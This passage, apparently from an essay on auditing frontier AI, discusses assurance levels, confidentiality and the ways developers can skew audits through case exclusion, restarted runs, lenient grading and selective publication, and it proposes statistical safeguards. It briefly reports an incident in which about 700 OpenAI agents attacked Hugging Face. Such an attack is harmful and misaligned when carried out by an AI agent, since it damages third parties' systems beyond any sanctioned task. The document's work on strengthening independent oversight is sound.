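*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such access routine. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, one of the two auditors in the Gemini pilot. Under the proposal, private auditors would examine whole companies as well as individual models, because even an unreleased model can cause harm inside a company. They would check the company's claims about misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

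The plan has four assurance levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) describes it as some outside testing with limited access.
- Level 2 adds more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
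- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Deeper access would help to show that the tested model was the real one and that nobody had hidden other results. It would not make the estimated failure rate more precise. An auditor with complete access who tests 300 cases and finds no failures still has an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate.

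Brundage and colleagues also want an overseer for auditors that could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the US board that supervises financial auditors. This seems necessary, since a company choosing among unsupervised auditors could hire the most lenient. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who may get more work if companies adopt the plan. That is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, although people who do audits also know best what goes wrong with them.

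### Why owners and data holders hold back

Giving more people access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. *How we protect confidential information* (2026), from the evaluator METR, describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it only by codename.

Developers also doubt that outside assessments are enough. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that they can supplement a developer's expertise and build confidence in its safety claims, but do not replace its internal safety processes. Supporting an audit also takes staff time. In the brain tumour challenge, preparing the hospitals took weeks, even though the organisers and the hospitals wanted the test to succeed.

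Data holders have legal duties to the people in their records. Even vetted researchers can request only data that are necessary and proportionate to their research, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish platform regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Authorities that apply the AI Act may also request only data they strictly need, and must delete the data afterwards.

Auditors argue that they need private information to tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to attack their computer systems. These precedents are persuasive for trade secrets but less so for patient records, because a hospital's contract with an auditor cannot undo the harm to a patient whose diagnosis leaks.

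An owner can reasonably stop an auditor from publishing model weights, patient records or instructions for a weapon. The owner has less reason to block publication of a failure rate, because it usually reveals little except how well the system works.

### Who controls each step

Whoever chooses the tests can leave out those that would expose a system's weaknesses, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking those a company has selected. In August 2026, METR investigated an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. But METR did not investigate earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's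 infrastructure or OpenAI's own response, and it published these limits.

Whoever chooses the test cases can change the measured failure rate without altering any results. In Grampian, Kheiron's manual excluded 3.9% of cases. If a system failed on 20% of those cases and 1% of the rest, excluding them would lower its measured failure rate from 1.7% to 1%. An exclusion can be legitimate, but the auditor should report how many cases it removed and why.

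A data holder can let an auditor choose cases without seeing them. The data holder first numbers every eligible record and registers a hash of the list, which fixes the list without revealing it. The auditor then supplies a random number, which agreed software uses to select the records. The data holder can't steer the selection because it didn't know the number when it fixed the list. The data holder could still have left unfavorable records off the list, so someone has to compare it with the original database.

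An auditor who depends on a company for its next contract may hesitate to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. An auditor who refuses fees can still have other ties to companies. METR says that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. If several companies or insurers paid into a shared fund and someone else chose the auditor, the auditor's income would depend less on satisfying any one company.

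A system's owner can raise its chance of passing an audit by stopping and restarting the test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires it to handle 3,000 cases without a failure. If the owner can stop the test at the first failure, blame a technical fault and start again with new cases, the chance of passing within ten attempts is 40%. Some runs do need to be stopped because of technical faults, so the contract should specify who can stop a run, and the auditor should report every stopped run.

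An owner that grades its own system's answers can also be lenient by deciding that borderline failures are acceptable. The auditor can reduce this risk by defining failure before grading begins and hiding from the graders which system produced each answer. The owner should still be able to point out factual errors, because auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to do this without letting them influence the conclusions.

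A system's owner can undo all these precautions by controlling which reports are published. Suppose five auditors each test 1,000 cases on a system that fails 1% of the time, and the owner releases only the most favourable report. The published failure rate would average about 0.65%, even if all five auditors did their work perfectly.

Companies that own AI systems have some control over what auditors publish. METR evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this arrangement and noted that it did not apply to the other reports on its site. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, Reuters reported in October 2026 that the two companies had sought control over what independent auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and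 OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information.

A company can protect its secrets without approving the auditor's conclusions. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR told readers that the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. This compromise is useful because the auditor, rather than the company, judges whether a cut matters. The arrangement for the double-blind test of Google's model was weaker because Google helped write the paper, although the paper reported no failure rate that Google could have softened.

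### Checking a test that nobody can see

Even when an auditor controls every step of an evaluation, readers must take much of it on trust. Suppose the auditor reports 12 failures in 3,000 secret prompts, a failure rate of 0.4%. Readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%, but they cannot check whether the prompts were realistic, whether the 12 answers were harmful, or whether the auditor ran the test at all.

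Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues instead that developers should test their systems against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. He contrasts AI systems, which are difficult to check, with AI-written mathematical proofs, which other people can check independently. Public tests make errors easier to find, but developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Auditors can get some of the benefit of public tests by publishing their software and grading rules while keeping the test items secret.

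They can also publish some of the items, like AILuminate's practice prompts, so that readers can judge what the secret test is like. The auditor should draw the public sample at random, because a hand-picked one could make a poor test look good.

Registering a plan before the test prevents some kinds of cheating. The auditor publishes the sample size, the definition of failure and the pass mark, along with a hash of the secret prompts and grading instructions. Adding a long random string to the files before hashing them stops anyone from guessing short prompts and checking the guesses against the hash. After the test, a second auditor can check the files against the hash to confirm that nobody changed them.

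Registration also makes honest changes visible. When OpenAI revised its forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates, readers could compare the new forecasts with the earlier registered version. But an auditor could register ten tests and report only the best result, so a registry works properly only if it requires every entry to have either a result or an explanation of why there is none. Registration also doesn't improve a badly designed test.

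A second auditor can grade the same answers without seeing the first auditor's grades. Suppose the first finds 40 failures and the second finds 30, of which 24 are the same. If each auditor's chance of spotting a failure doesn't depend on whether the other spotted it, the estimated total is

(40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Together the two auditors found 46 failures, so they probably missed about four. If some failures are hard for anyone to spot, both auditors will tend to miss the same ones, and the true total will be higher.

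Regrading the same answers doesn't reduce sampling error. Two auditors who both find 12 failures in the same 3,000 answers have still tested only 3,000 cases. To check whether those cases were representative, the second auditor has to draw a new sample, which costs more and requires the data holder's permission again.

The published margin of error should cover more than sampling. If the 3,000 prompts were old public conversations used in place of current private ones, an error as large as the average in OpenAI's WildChat comparison, a factor of 2.44, would put the real failure rate at about 0.16% or 1%. Both are outside the 0.2% to 0.6% interval that readers would calculate from the sample size alone.
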